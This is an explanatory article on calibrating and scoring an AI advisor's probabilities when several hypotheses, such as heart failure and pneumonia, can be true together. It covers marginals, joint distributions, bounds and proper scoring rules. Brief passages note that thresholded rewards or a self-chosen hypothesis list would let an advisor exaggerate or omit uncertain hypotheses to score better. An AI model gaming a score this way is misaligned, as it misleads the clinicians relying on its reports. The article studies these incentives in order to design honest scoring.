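# Scoring and calibrating AI confidence when several hypotheses can be true at once

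## What it means for hypotheses to overlap, and what the numbers stand for

AI systems that help explain a patient's symptoms, a machine fault or an accident often list possible explanations with a probability for each. Researchers check whether these probabilities are reliable by comparing them with what turned out to be true. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for doing this, for forecasts where exactly one outcome occurs, such as rain or no rain. But a list of explanations can include several that may be true of the same case. These are overlapping hypotheses.

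Take a patient who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The patient may have heart failure (hypothesis A), pneumonia (hypothesis B), both or neither. Suppose that an AI advisor, having read the notes, holds these beliefs:

| | Pneumonia (B) | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure (A) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| No heart failure | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

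The four inner numbers are joint probabilities. Together they form a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of true and false hypotheses. The combinations are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning exactly one holds, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The marginal probability of heart failure is the probability that the patient has it, whether or not they also have pneumonia. It is the sum of two cells, 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. The marginal probability of pneumonia is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.

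An advisor that reports only the marginals will therefore show 60% and 50%. These correctly add up to 110%, because patients with both conditions count towards both figures. Subtracting the double-counted 0.40 from 1.10 leaves 0.70, the probability that at least one condition is present. The 1.10 is also the average number of these conditions that the advisor expects in such a patient: 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.10. Dividing both marginals by 1.10 would make them add up to 100%, but the resulting 55% and 45% would understate both probabilities. Many readers still treat such hypotheses as competing, which psychologists call the zero-sum fallacy.

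Totals like this occur in real emergency departments. Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006), in *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, studied 514 breathless patients aged 65 or over at a Paris hospital, where senior doctors settled the final diagnoses from the complete charts. Fluid on the lungs caused by the heart was present in 43%, pneumonia in 35%, a flare-up of chronic lung disease in 32%, a blood clot in the lung in 18% and acute asthma in 3%, which adds up to 131%. The paper reports that 47% had "more than two" diagnoses, which almost certainly means two or more, since the listed causes average only 1.3 per patient. *Value of arterial blood gas analysis in patients with acute dyspnea* describes a different group of 530 patients, 22% of whom had more than one cause.

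The overlap matters for treatment. Ray and colleagues counted the first treatment of a patient with heart failure and pneumonia as appropriate only if it covered both, for instance with a diuretic and antibiotics. Of all patients in the study, 32% received inappropriate first treatment. Of these, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the others. The study was observational, but the association remained after adjustment for other risk factors.

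### Three kinds of overlap

**Causes that co-occur.** Heart failure and pneumonia are separate conditions that one person can have at the same time. Doctors call this principle Hickam's dictum, which *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* quotes as "A man can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". Having one disease often changes the probability of having another. In the running example, pneumonia has a probability of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 if the patient has heart failure, and only 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 if not. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 instead of 0.40.

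There is a medical reason to expect such a link, since Ray and colleagues list pneumonia as a cause of the heart-related fluid in 38 of their patients. Such links seem to be common. MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* describes a study that collected medical articles about multiple diagnoses and found a causal connection in 40% of cases. Other cases involved a condition the patient already had, or one without symptoms that doctors found by chance. A Newswise research alert on the same study calls independent diseases that each cause symptoms "a rare minority". Published case reports are a poor sample of ordinary patients, so these percentages may not apply in an emergency department.

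**Nested hypotheses.** A list may contain both "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia". Whenever the narrower hypothesis is true, so is the broader one. The advisor that gives pneumonia 0.50 can therefore give bacterial pneumonia at most 0.50. The overlap comes from the meaning of the words, so no fact about patients could remove it.

When one hypothesis is nested inside another, the record of what was true can leave out the broader one. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of hospital notes labelled with 8,930 diagnosis and procedure codes. The codes form a hierarchy, and human coders must always choose the most specific one. A patient with bacterial pneumonia therefore has no separate entry for pneumonia, and a correct forecast of "pneumonia" will look like a mistake unless someone adds the broader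 category.

**Questions with several acceptable answers.** If someone asks for an over-the-counter headache drug, acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. The hypotheses here have the form "this answer is acceptable" and don't describe conditions that occur together in a patient. A well-informed advisor could give each of them a probability near 1. The number of acceptable answers depends on how the question is worded, and asking for "the active ingredient in Tylenol" leaves only one.

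### "This is true" and "this is worth considering"

A probability can be checked only against a statement that is true or false. In the running example, A is the statement that this patient has heart failure now. Including a disease in a list of candidate diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis, often means only that the disease could explain the findings and deserves a closer look. A doctor might be nearly certain that heart failure and pneumonia both deserve a test, while giving the patient a 0.60 chance of having heart failure and a 0.50 chance of having pneumonia.

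Whether a hypothesis is worth considering also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard rule that a hypothesis is worth acting on when its probability is at least the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. If missing a blood clot in the lung is 19 times as bad as testing a patient who doesn't have one, the threshold is 1/20. A clot with a probability of 0.05 is then worth considering, even though 19 out of 20 such patients won't have one.

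Even a diagnosis on a chart may be provisional in this sense. In *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,385 adults for whom emergency doctors in Hannover had recorded pneumonia. The discharge diagnosis agreed in 663 cases, just under half. Simon and colleagues conclude that pneumonia in this setting is a "working diagnosis", but concede that relying on discharge diagnoses may exaggerate the disagreement.

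AI datasets also mix the two meanings. For *DDXPlus*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) simulated roughly 1.3 million patients, each with exactly one underlying disease and a list of plausible diseases whose scores add up to 1. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) use this dataset to train a language model to name three diagnoses with a confidence for each, and they treat all the plausible diseases as correct at once. A calibrated confidence of 0.9 for pneumonia then means that pneumonia is on the list in nine out of ten such cases, though far fewer of those patients may actually have it. Puri and colleagues note that confidences need not add up to 1 when several answers are right, yet their sample output gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. One sample is weak evidence about the model, but it shows how easily the habit of making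 confidences add up to 1 persists.

*MentalBench (2026)*, a test of psychiatric diagnosis, contains 6,525 cases that leave out the evidence needed to distinguish between two disorders, so the correct answer lists both. Both disorders fit the description, but the patient does not necessarily have both. If one disorder rules out the other, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, even when it is reasonable to consider both.

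It can also be unclear whether a hypothesis means that the patient has a disease or that the disease is causing the symptoms. A patient may have had stable heart failure for years and be breathless today only because of pneumonia. Hypothesis A is then true, but "heart failure is causing this breathlessness" is false. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* bases its method on this difference, giving a diagnostic score of zero to a disease that could not have caused any of the symptoms, however likely the patient is to have it. An advisor can give a probability for either statement, as long as whoever checks the outcome is judging the same one.

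### Calibration and the Brier score

Once a statement is clear, we can check its probability against outcomes. A single case settles little, because if the advisor gives heart failure 0.60 and the patient turns out not to have it, the advisor had still given that outcome 0.40. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies over many cases. Among all the patients for whom the advisor says 60%, about 60% should have heart failure. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that checks 123 rain forecasts in this way. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, 8 were followed by rain, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. Grouping similar forecasts into bins, as the table does, is still the usual method.

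A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a rule that would stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they expected because it scored better. For one event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the stated probability of heart failure is 0.60, the penalty is (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 if the patient has it and (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36 if not.

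Now suppose that the advisor believes 0.60 and considers reporting something else. The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.60 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 0.80 to sound more decisive raises it to 0.28, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.40. Retreating to 0.50 costs 0.25. In general, for a belief p and a report q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

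The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report has the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the same property for scores that count as rewards, where the honest report has the highest expected score.

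Two details of Brier's paper still cause confusion. Brier added up the squared differences over all outcomes, so a yes-or-no event contributes twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", and the score runs from 0 to 2. The version above gives half that score. Brier also required the outcomes to be "mutually exclusive and exhaustive", with probabilities that add up to 1. The four cells of the table meet this condition, but heart failure and pneumonia as a pair do not. Scoring a whole list of overlapping hypotheses therefore requires another choice of method.

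An advisor can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the case at hand. In the Paris study, 43% of patients had heart-related fluid on the lungs. An advisor that said 43% for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to treat. Suppose a second advisor gave half of the same patients 80% and the other half 6%, and these figures also matched the frequencies. Both advisors would be calibrated, but the average Brier score would be 0.245 for the first and 0.108 for the second, because the second distinguishes between patients.

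Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call a forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution "climatological". They recommend making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as calibration allows. A proper scoring rule is sensitive to both sharpness and calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues show how its average splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The calibration loss is zero for both advisors, while the refinement loss comes from giving the same number to patients whose outcomes differ.

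### The assumption of one right answer

Most research on the confidence of AI systems has assumed that each question has a single right answer. Wang and colleagues observe this in training-free methods for language models. Several of those methods ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat agreement among its answers as confidence. This fails when the model gives different answers that are all correct. Henning and colleagues find that most calibration measures likewise target yes-or-no questions or a choice of exactly one category.

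In medicine, assuming that a patient has only one condition can hide a model's errors. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) cite a figure that more than half of people aged 65 and over have two or more conditions. They built 1,600 simulated patients with one to four conditions each and had six language models, including GPT-5.6, interview them. No model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of the interviews. Yet on a conventional test, which gives credit for naming any one true condition, the models did better as the number of conditions rose. Missing information explains only part of the failure. Even with the full record, the best model got 26% of the sets right on one of the two sources of cases, where a simple statistical classifier got between 79% and 99%. The test scores sets of diagnoses without probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the models' confidence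 was well calibrated.

Engineers and investigators face the same situation. A website may go down because a disk was nearly full and a software update began writing large log files, though neither alone would have caused a problem. A factory fire may involve both faulty wiring and a disabled alarm. If the evidence for each factor is strong, an honest advisor might give both 90%, but can't do so in a format where the probabilities must add up to 100%.

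## Which numbers an advisor can report, and what each leaves out

Online forecasting platforms, where people give probabilities for future events, have separate formats for competing and overlapping outcomes. On Metaculus, multiple choice questions are for cases where exactly one option will occur, such as the winner of an election. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and an "Auto-sum" button rescales them if they don't. Metaculus also has question groups for related questions that should stay separate, and their probabilities can add up to any total. Manifold gives question writers the same choice. FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions* describes an AI forecasting tool with a separate format for nested hypotheses, such as the oil price passing each of several levels. Those probabilities don't have to add up to 100% either.

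An AI advisor faces a similar choice. For the breathless patient with a 0.60 chance of heart failure and a 0.50 chance of pneumonia, it could report any of the following:

| Report | Numbers | Decisions it serves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals | Heart failure 0.60, pneumonia 0.50 | Whether to treat each condition | How often the two occur together |
| Normalised shares | Heart failure 0.545, pneumonia 0.455 | How to divide a fixed resource between the two | How likely either condition is |
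| Full joint distribution | Both 0.40, heart failure only 0.20, pneumonia only 0.10, neither 0.30 | Any decision about these two conditions | Nothing about these two, but its length doubles with each added hypothesis |
| Marginals plus combinations | 0.60 and 0.50, with both 0.40, at least one 0.70, neither 0.30 | Treating each, testing for either, whether to stop looking | On longer lists, any combination the advisor didn't choose to report |

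### Marginals and normalised shares

A doctor deciding whether to treat heart failure needs the marginal probability that the patient has it, which is 0.60 here. Whether the patient also has pneumonia matters to this decision only if it changes the benefit or harm of the treatment. The doctor can compare the marginal with the threshold for acting, which would be 0.50 if giving a needless diuretic and leaving heart failure untreated were equally harmful.

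The normalised share doesn't work with such a threshold, because it depends on what else is on the list. If the advisor adds "bacterial pneumonia" as a separate entry with a probability of 0.40, the marginals total 1.50, and the share for heart failure drops from 0.545 to 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.40. That is below the threshold, although the probability of heart failure is still 0.60. Shares also don't show how likely the conditions are. Marginals of 0.06 and 0.05 produce shares of 0.545 and 0.455, and so do marginals of 0.90 and 0.75. A reader needs the original total to recover the marginals.

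The share is the fraction of all expected diagnoses that are heart failure. Among 100 patients like this one, the advisor expects 60 cases of heart failure and 50 of pneumonia, so heart failure's share is 60 out of 110, or 54.5%. A hospital might use that figure to divide specialists' hours between the two conditions, but it is of little use to a doctor treating one patient.

### What the marginals imply about combinations

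Some decisions depend on both conditions at once. Whether to order a test that can detect either one, such as a chest X-ray, depends partly on the probability that at least one is present. Whether to stop looking for other explanations depends on the probability that neither is present. The marginals limit these probabilities but don't determine them.

Let x be the probability of both. Then heart failure alone has probability 0.60 − x and pneumonia alone has 0.50 − x. Since all four combinations must add up to 1, neither has x − 0.10. None of these can be negative, so x lies between 0.10 and 0.50. All four columns below have the same marginals:

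| | Least overlap | Independent | Advisor's beliefs | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Heart failure only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| At least one | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

For any two hypotheses with marginals p and q, the limits are

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

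max(p, q) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p + q).

Fréchet (1935) derived these limits in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, though they were implicit in earlier work by George Boole. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) notes that the limits on "both" are sharp, meaning that some joint distribution reaches each of them. The outer columns of the table show those distributions, so no calculation from 0.60 and 0.50 alone could narrow the range.

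A common shortcut is to assume that the conditions are independent, which makes the chance of at least one 1 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. Puri and colleagues use this formula in their evaluation when several answers can be right. But the advisor believes the chance is 0.70. Suppose a doctor stops looking for other causes once the chance of "neither" is below 0.25. The doctor would stop if given the shortcut's 0.20, but should keep looking if given the advisor's 0.30. The shortcut overstates the chance of at least one condition when the two tend to occur together, and understates it when they tend to exclude each other.

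The marginals also give little guidance on what to do after a positive test. If the doctor confirms heart failure, the probability of pneumonia becomes P(both) / 0.60. The marginals allow any value from 0.17 to 0.83, while the advisor's estimate is 0.67.

The ranges for "both" and "at least one" have the same width, which is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, so they are wide only when the advisor is quite unsure about both conditions. In this example the width is 0.40. If one condition had a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.02, the chance of at least one would have to lie between 0.95 and 0.97, and the difference would affect few decisions.

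*Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) extends the limits to statements such as "at least three of these five conditions are present". Unless a few conditions are much more common than the rest, the upper limit is the sum of the marginals divided by the number of conditions required. In the Paris emergency department study, the percentages for the five listed causes add up to 131%, so at most 131 / 2 = 65.5% of patients could have had two or more of them. Salako's formula for the lower limit gives 9%, so the five percentages alone only place the share of patients with multiple causes between 9% and 65.5%.

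Reporting probabilities for pairs of conditions as well can sharply narrow the range for the chance that a patient has at least one condition. Suppose the advisor also lists a blood clot in the lung at 0.05, and gives the clot a 0.02 chance of occurring with heart failure and 0.02 with pneumonia. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017) shows that the best limits from marginals alone are the largest marginal and the sum of the marginals, capped at 1. Here, those limits are 0.60 and 1.00. With the pairs, the chance is at least the sum of the marginals minus the sum of the pairs, 1.15 − 0.44 = 0.71. The exact value is 0.71 plus the chance of all three conditions, which can't exceed the smallest pair probability, 0.02, so the range shrinks to between 0.71 and 0.73.

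### Models that avoid listing every combination

With n hypotheses there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, which is 1,024 for ten hypotheses and more than a million for twenty. A full joint distribution gives a probability for each combination, so an advisor can't usefully print one for a long list.

Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, proposes reporting only the most likely combinations and spreading the remaining probability equally over the others. For the breathless patient, a list of the top two would be "both" at 0.40 and "neither" at 0.30. Splitting the remaining 0.30 equally would give "heart failure only" and "pneumonia only" 0.15 each, instead of 0.20 and 0.10. The marginals calculated from this list would be 0.55 for each condition, so the shorter report would no longer show that heart failure is more likely.

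Another approach is to model how causes produce symptoms and calculate the probabilities of combinations of causes from that. A well-known example is QMR-DT, a probabilistic network for internal medicine that researchers built from an earlier diagnostic program, Quick Medical Reference. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999, online 2011) describes it as covering about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. It allows a patient to have any combination of these diseases, which makes about 2⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 181 digits.

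According to *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (1999, online 2013), some findings in QMR-DT have as many as 150 possible causes. A table giving the probability of such a finding for every combination of causes would need 2¹⁵⁰ rows, which is too many to list. QMR-DT instead uses the noisy-OR rule, which needs only one number for each cause and one for everything else. Each disease that is present has some chance of producing the finding on its own. The rule assumes that the causes fail independently, so it multiplies their chances of failure to get the probability that the finding is absent.

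Consider a new patient, about whom the advisor knows nothing yet. It gives heart failure a probability of 0.20 and pneumonia 0.10, and treats them as independent. Heart failure produces breathlessness with probability 0.80, pneumonia with probability 0.60, and all other causes together with probability 0.10. A patient with both conditions is then breathless with probability 1 − 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.928. The advisor now learns that the patient is breathless. It multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the chance of breathlessness, then divides by the total, 0.289:

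| Combination | Before | Chance of breathlessness | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.928 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| Heart failure only | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.51 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.051 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.25 |

The breathlessness has raised the probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.24. If a test then confirms heart failure, the probability of pneumonia falls back to 0.11, because heart failure is enough to account for the breathlessness. If the test rules heart failure out, the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.42. This is called explaining away. The two diseases were independent before the advisor knew about the symptom, and became dependent only because either could have caused it.

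In the running example, confirming heart failure instead raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.50 to 0.67. A noisy-OR network with only these two diseases, independent at the start, could never produce that result. Each present finding makes the association between them more negative or leaves it unchanged, and absent findings don't change it. The advisor needs a direct link between the diseases, such as one for pneumonia triggering heart failure. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 1990, online 2013) states that QMR-DT had no such links. This is a serious gap for conditions that often occur together.

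A compact model can still be slow to use. Heckerman's *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989, online 2013) gives an exact method for networks of this kind, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of findings present. Jaakkola and Jordan put the practical limit at about 20 such findings. The difficult published cases they studied had a median of 36, and they estimated that exact calculation would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. Researchers therefore used approximations, such as random sampling.

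### Good marginals still depend on combinations

An advisor that reports only marginals still has to consider how the hypotheses interact. Heckerman and Shwe tested this in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (1993, online 2013) on 20 difficult hospital cases, 11 of which had more than one confirmed disorder. They compared three models built from the same medical knowledge. The first assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and rescaled the prior probabilities to add up to 1. The second calculated each disease's probability separately, ignoring other diseases that might explain the same findings. The third was the noisy-OR network.

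In the first case, where the patient had four disorders, the noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. The one-disease model gave no disease a probability that high, and the model that calculated each disease separately did so for 43 of the 50 diseases the network ranked highest. Across the cases, Heckerman and Shwe found that forcing the probabilities to add up to 1 made them too low, while calculating each disease separately made them too high because several diseases could each be treated as the full explanation for the same symptom. The noisy-OR results agreed best with the final diagnoses overall, though the one-disease model did better in some cases with a single disorder.

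The study's 20 cases are too few to show whether any of the models was calibrated, but the errors have a clear mechanism. The second error is a warning for AI advisors, because removing the requirement that a list add up to 100% isn't enough if the advisor then judges each explanation as though the others didn't exist.

### The entry "something else"

Heckerman and Shwe's cases also show why a list needs an entry for causes it doesn't name. In three of the 20 cases, the noisy-OR network ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. A list of the ten most likely diseases would have left it out each time, and a reader who took the list as complete would have wrongly ruled it out.

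When hypotheses are mutually exclusive, "something else" gets whatever probability the others leave over. The breathless patient can have several of the listed conditions at once, and their probabilities add up to 1.10, so the same subtraction gives an impossible −0.10. The advisor has to estimate "something else" separately and specify what it means. "None of the listed conditions" has a probability of 0.30. "An unlisted condition is contributing" is a broader claim, since someone with heart failure can also have a blood clot. If every breathless patient has some cause, the broader claim has a probability of at least 0.30, and it could be much higher.

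Noisy-OR networks can account for unlisted causes. Henrion (1991, online 2013), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, describes a "leak" event that can produce a finding when no listed disease is present. In the worked example, the leak was the 0.10 chance of breathlessness from other causes, which is why "neither" kept a probability of 0.25. Without the leak, every breathless patient in the model would have heart failure or pneumonia.

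The meaning of "something else" also changes whenever the list does. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes an "Other" outcome for events with only one winner. It covers everyone not yet named, such as a candidate who joins a race late, and it narrows as new names are added. Polymarket therefore advises traders to avoid betting on "Other" directly. If the medical advisor adds the blood clot from the earlier example, the probability of "none of the listed conditions" falls from 0.30 to between 0.27 and 0.29. Whoever checks the forecast later needs to know which list it referred to.

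### Marginals alone, or combinations as well

An advisor has good reason to report only marginals. Ten hypotheses require only ten numbers, and a doctor can use each one to decide about one treatment. Ten hypotheses also form 45 pairs, many so rare that it takes a long time to gather enough cases to check their probabilities. Reporting more numbers also creates more chances for contradiction. If an advisor gave two hypotheses probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, it could not consistently report a 0.05 chance that both are true, because that chance must be at least 0.10.

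Marginals alone can't support a decision about whether to stop looking, and assuming the conditions are independent can overestimate or underestimate the chance that at least one is present. An advisor can solve most of this problem by also reporting the probability that none of the listed conditions is present. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one. With only two conditions, it also determines the probability of both. If the marginals are 0.60 and 0.50 and the probability of at least one is 0.70, the probability of both is 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.70 = 0.40. Marginals with a "none of these" entry therefore seem the best default for a list of any length.

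Probabilities for particular pairs are worth adding when the combination would change the treatment and neither marginal is close to 0 or 1. An advisor can also express the link between two hypotheses as a pair of conditional probabilities. In what Metaculus calls a conditional pair, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. Once the outcome is known, the site scores only the forecast whose condition came true. For the breathless patient, the advisor would report a 0.67 chance of pneumonia if heart failure is present and 0.25 if it is absent. Together with the 0.60 for heart failure, they determine the whole joint distribution, and they suit a doctor waiting for the result of a heart test.

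## Scoring rules for separate and joint probabilities

To compare two AI advisors, a hospital needs a single score for each, calculated from the advisor's probabilities and the conditions the patients turned out to have. The simplest method is to score each hypothesis as a separate yes-or-no forecast and add up the penalties. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) defines the penalty for a set of forecasts this way, and proves that for every self-contradictory set there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens. The events can be related in any way, so the definition covers conditions that co-occur as well as nested hypotheses such as "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia".

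### Adding up the scores

Suppose the advisor reports its true beliefs about the breathless patient, 0.60 for heart failure and 0.50 for pneumonia. The Brier penalties are:

| What the patient has | Probability | Heart failure penalty | Pneumonia penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heart failure only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
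| Neither | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results gives an expected penalty of 0.490.

The link between the two conditions has no effect on this figure. The heart failure penalty is 0.16 in both rows where the patient has heart failure, so those rows contribute (0.40 + 0.20) × 0.16, and only the marginal of 0.60 matters. The same goes for pneumonia. If the advisor reports a for heart failure and b for pneumonia, the expected total is

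[0.60(1 − a)² + 0.40a²] + [0.50(1 − b)² + 0.50b²] = 0.490 + (a − 0.60)² + (b − 0.50)².

The last two terms can't be negative, and both are zero only when a is 0.60 and b is 0.50, so no other pair of reports scores as well. This would still be true if the conditions were independent or rarely occurred together.

The argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule and a list of any length. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the events depend on each other. Each hypothesis therefore has its own term, which the advisor can minimise only by reporting that hypothesis's marginal. The table below adds the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

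| Report | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Expected Brier total | Expected log total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest marginals | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.490 | 1.366 |
| Normalised shares | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.495 | 1.376 |
| Both too low | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.570 | 1.534 |

Normalising worsens the expected Brier score only slightly here because the marginals add up to only 1.10. The average Brier difference of 0.005 would reach twice its standard error after about 1,100 patients like this one. The difference grows with the overlap. If an advisor believes that two causes of a website failure each have a probability of 0.90, normalising them to 0.50 each raises the expected Brier total from 0.18 to 0.50.

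If the answer format requires the numbers to add up to 100%, reporting 0.55 and 0.45 for the breathless patient gives the lowest expected Brier penalty. Each number is 0.05 below the marginal probability, and both also differ from the normalised shares.

Some natural-looking penalties don't encourage honesty. Predd and colleagues give the example of the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome. If the belief is 0.60, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.48, a report of 0.65 has 0.47, and a report of 1.00 has the lowest, 0.40. For pneumonia, where the belief is 0.50, every report has the same expected penalty.

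An evaluator can also undo a proper score's incentive for honesty by how they use the score. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as a success whenever the Brier total is below 0.40. The honest advisor never succeeds, since its total is always 0.41 or 0.61. If it exaggerated heart failure to 0.70, its total would be 0.34 whenever the patient has heart failure, so it would succeed 60% of the time. MacKay (2025) makes this point in *Who has the best probabilities?* about a weather forecaster's bonus, which should be proportional to the Brier score and not depend on passing a threshold. Prizes for first place have the same problem, because a forecaster who is slightly behind near the end can gain by taking risks.

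The list of hypotheses must also stay fixed, because an advisor that chooses what to list can lower its total penalty by leaving out the ones it is unsure about.

### Rare hypotheses and near-certain errors

The Brier and log scores both reward honest marginals, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect advisors is better. The disagreement is greatest for rare hypotheses. Suppose the advisor believes that the patient has a 0.05 chance of a blood clot in the lung. The table shows how much various misreports add to the expected penalty:

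| Misreport | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure reported as 0.55 instead of 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Clot reported as 0.001 instead of 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| Clot reported as 0 instead of 0.05 | 0.0025 | Infinite |

The Brier score penalizes all three errors about equally, although the first would change few decisions and the other two could lead a doctor to skip a test for a dangerous condition.

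MacKay attributes the difference to how sensitive each score is to small errors. If the true probability is p and the forecast is off by a small amount e, the expected Brier penalty rises by e² for any p. The expected log penalty rises by about e² / (2p(1 − p)), which is 2e² when p is 0.50, about 10e² when p is 0.05, and about 50e² when p is 0.01.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score because it can favor a forecast that calls a fairly common event impossible. He considers an event with a true probability of 1/10 and two constant forecasts, 0 and 1/4. The forecast of 0 ranks first because its expected Brier penalty is 0.100, compared with 0.1125 for the forecast of 1/4. Jewson regards this ranking as plainly wrong, and the log score reverses it.

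The true value of 1/10 scores 0.090, better than either forecast, so the example doesn't show that the Brier score encourages dishonesty. It concerns how to rank two wrong forecasts, and that depends on what people will use them for. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the log score for a rare event such as drought in the UK. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also describes the log score as suitable when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous. By that standard, a list that includes blood clots needs the log score, at least alongside the Brier score.

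Under the log score, an advisor that gives 0 to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so one such error in 10,000 cases makes its average penalty infinite. The Brier penalty for one yes-or-no forecast never exceeds 1, but it barely separates degrees of false certainty. An advisor that gives 0.99 to a false hypothesis gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, and one that gives it 0.9999 gets 0.9998. The corresponding log penalties are 4.6 and 9.2.

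Programmers often avoid infinite log scores by clipping, which means setting a minimum for the probability used in the score. *RCProb* (2026), which presents a method for extracting probabilistic rules from groups of decision trees, also reports the Brier score, partly because it needs no clipping. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows that the clipped log score is no longer proper. For example, if the minimum is 0.001 and an advisor believes a patient has a rare disease with probability 0.002, reporting 0.002 has an expected penalty of 0.0144. Reporting 0 lowers this to 0.0138, because clipping limits the penalty if the patient has the disease and there is no penalty otherwise.

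A safer solution is to restrict the advisor's reports to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 and score them without clipping. Honest reporting remains optimal for every belief inside that range. MacKay describes a similar precaution, Cromwell's rule, under which nobody should give a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### Weighting hypotheses by their stakes

A plain sum gives a mistake about a blood clot the same weight as a mistake about a mild cold. It also gives extra weight to any condition that appears under several names. If the list contains pneumonia and four types of pneumonia, lung infections account for five of the terms.

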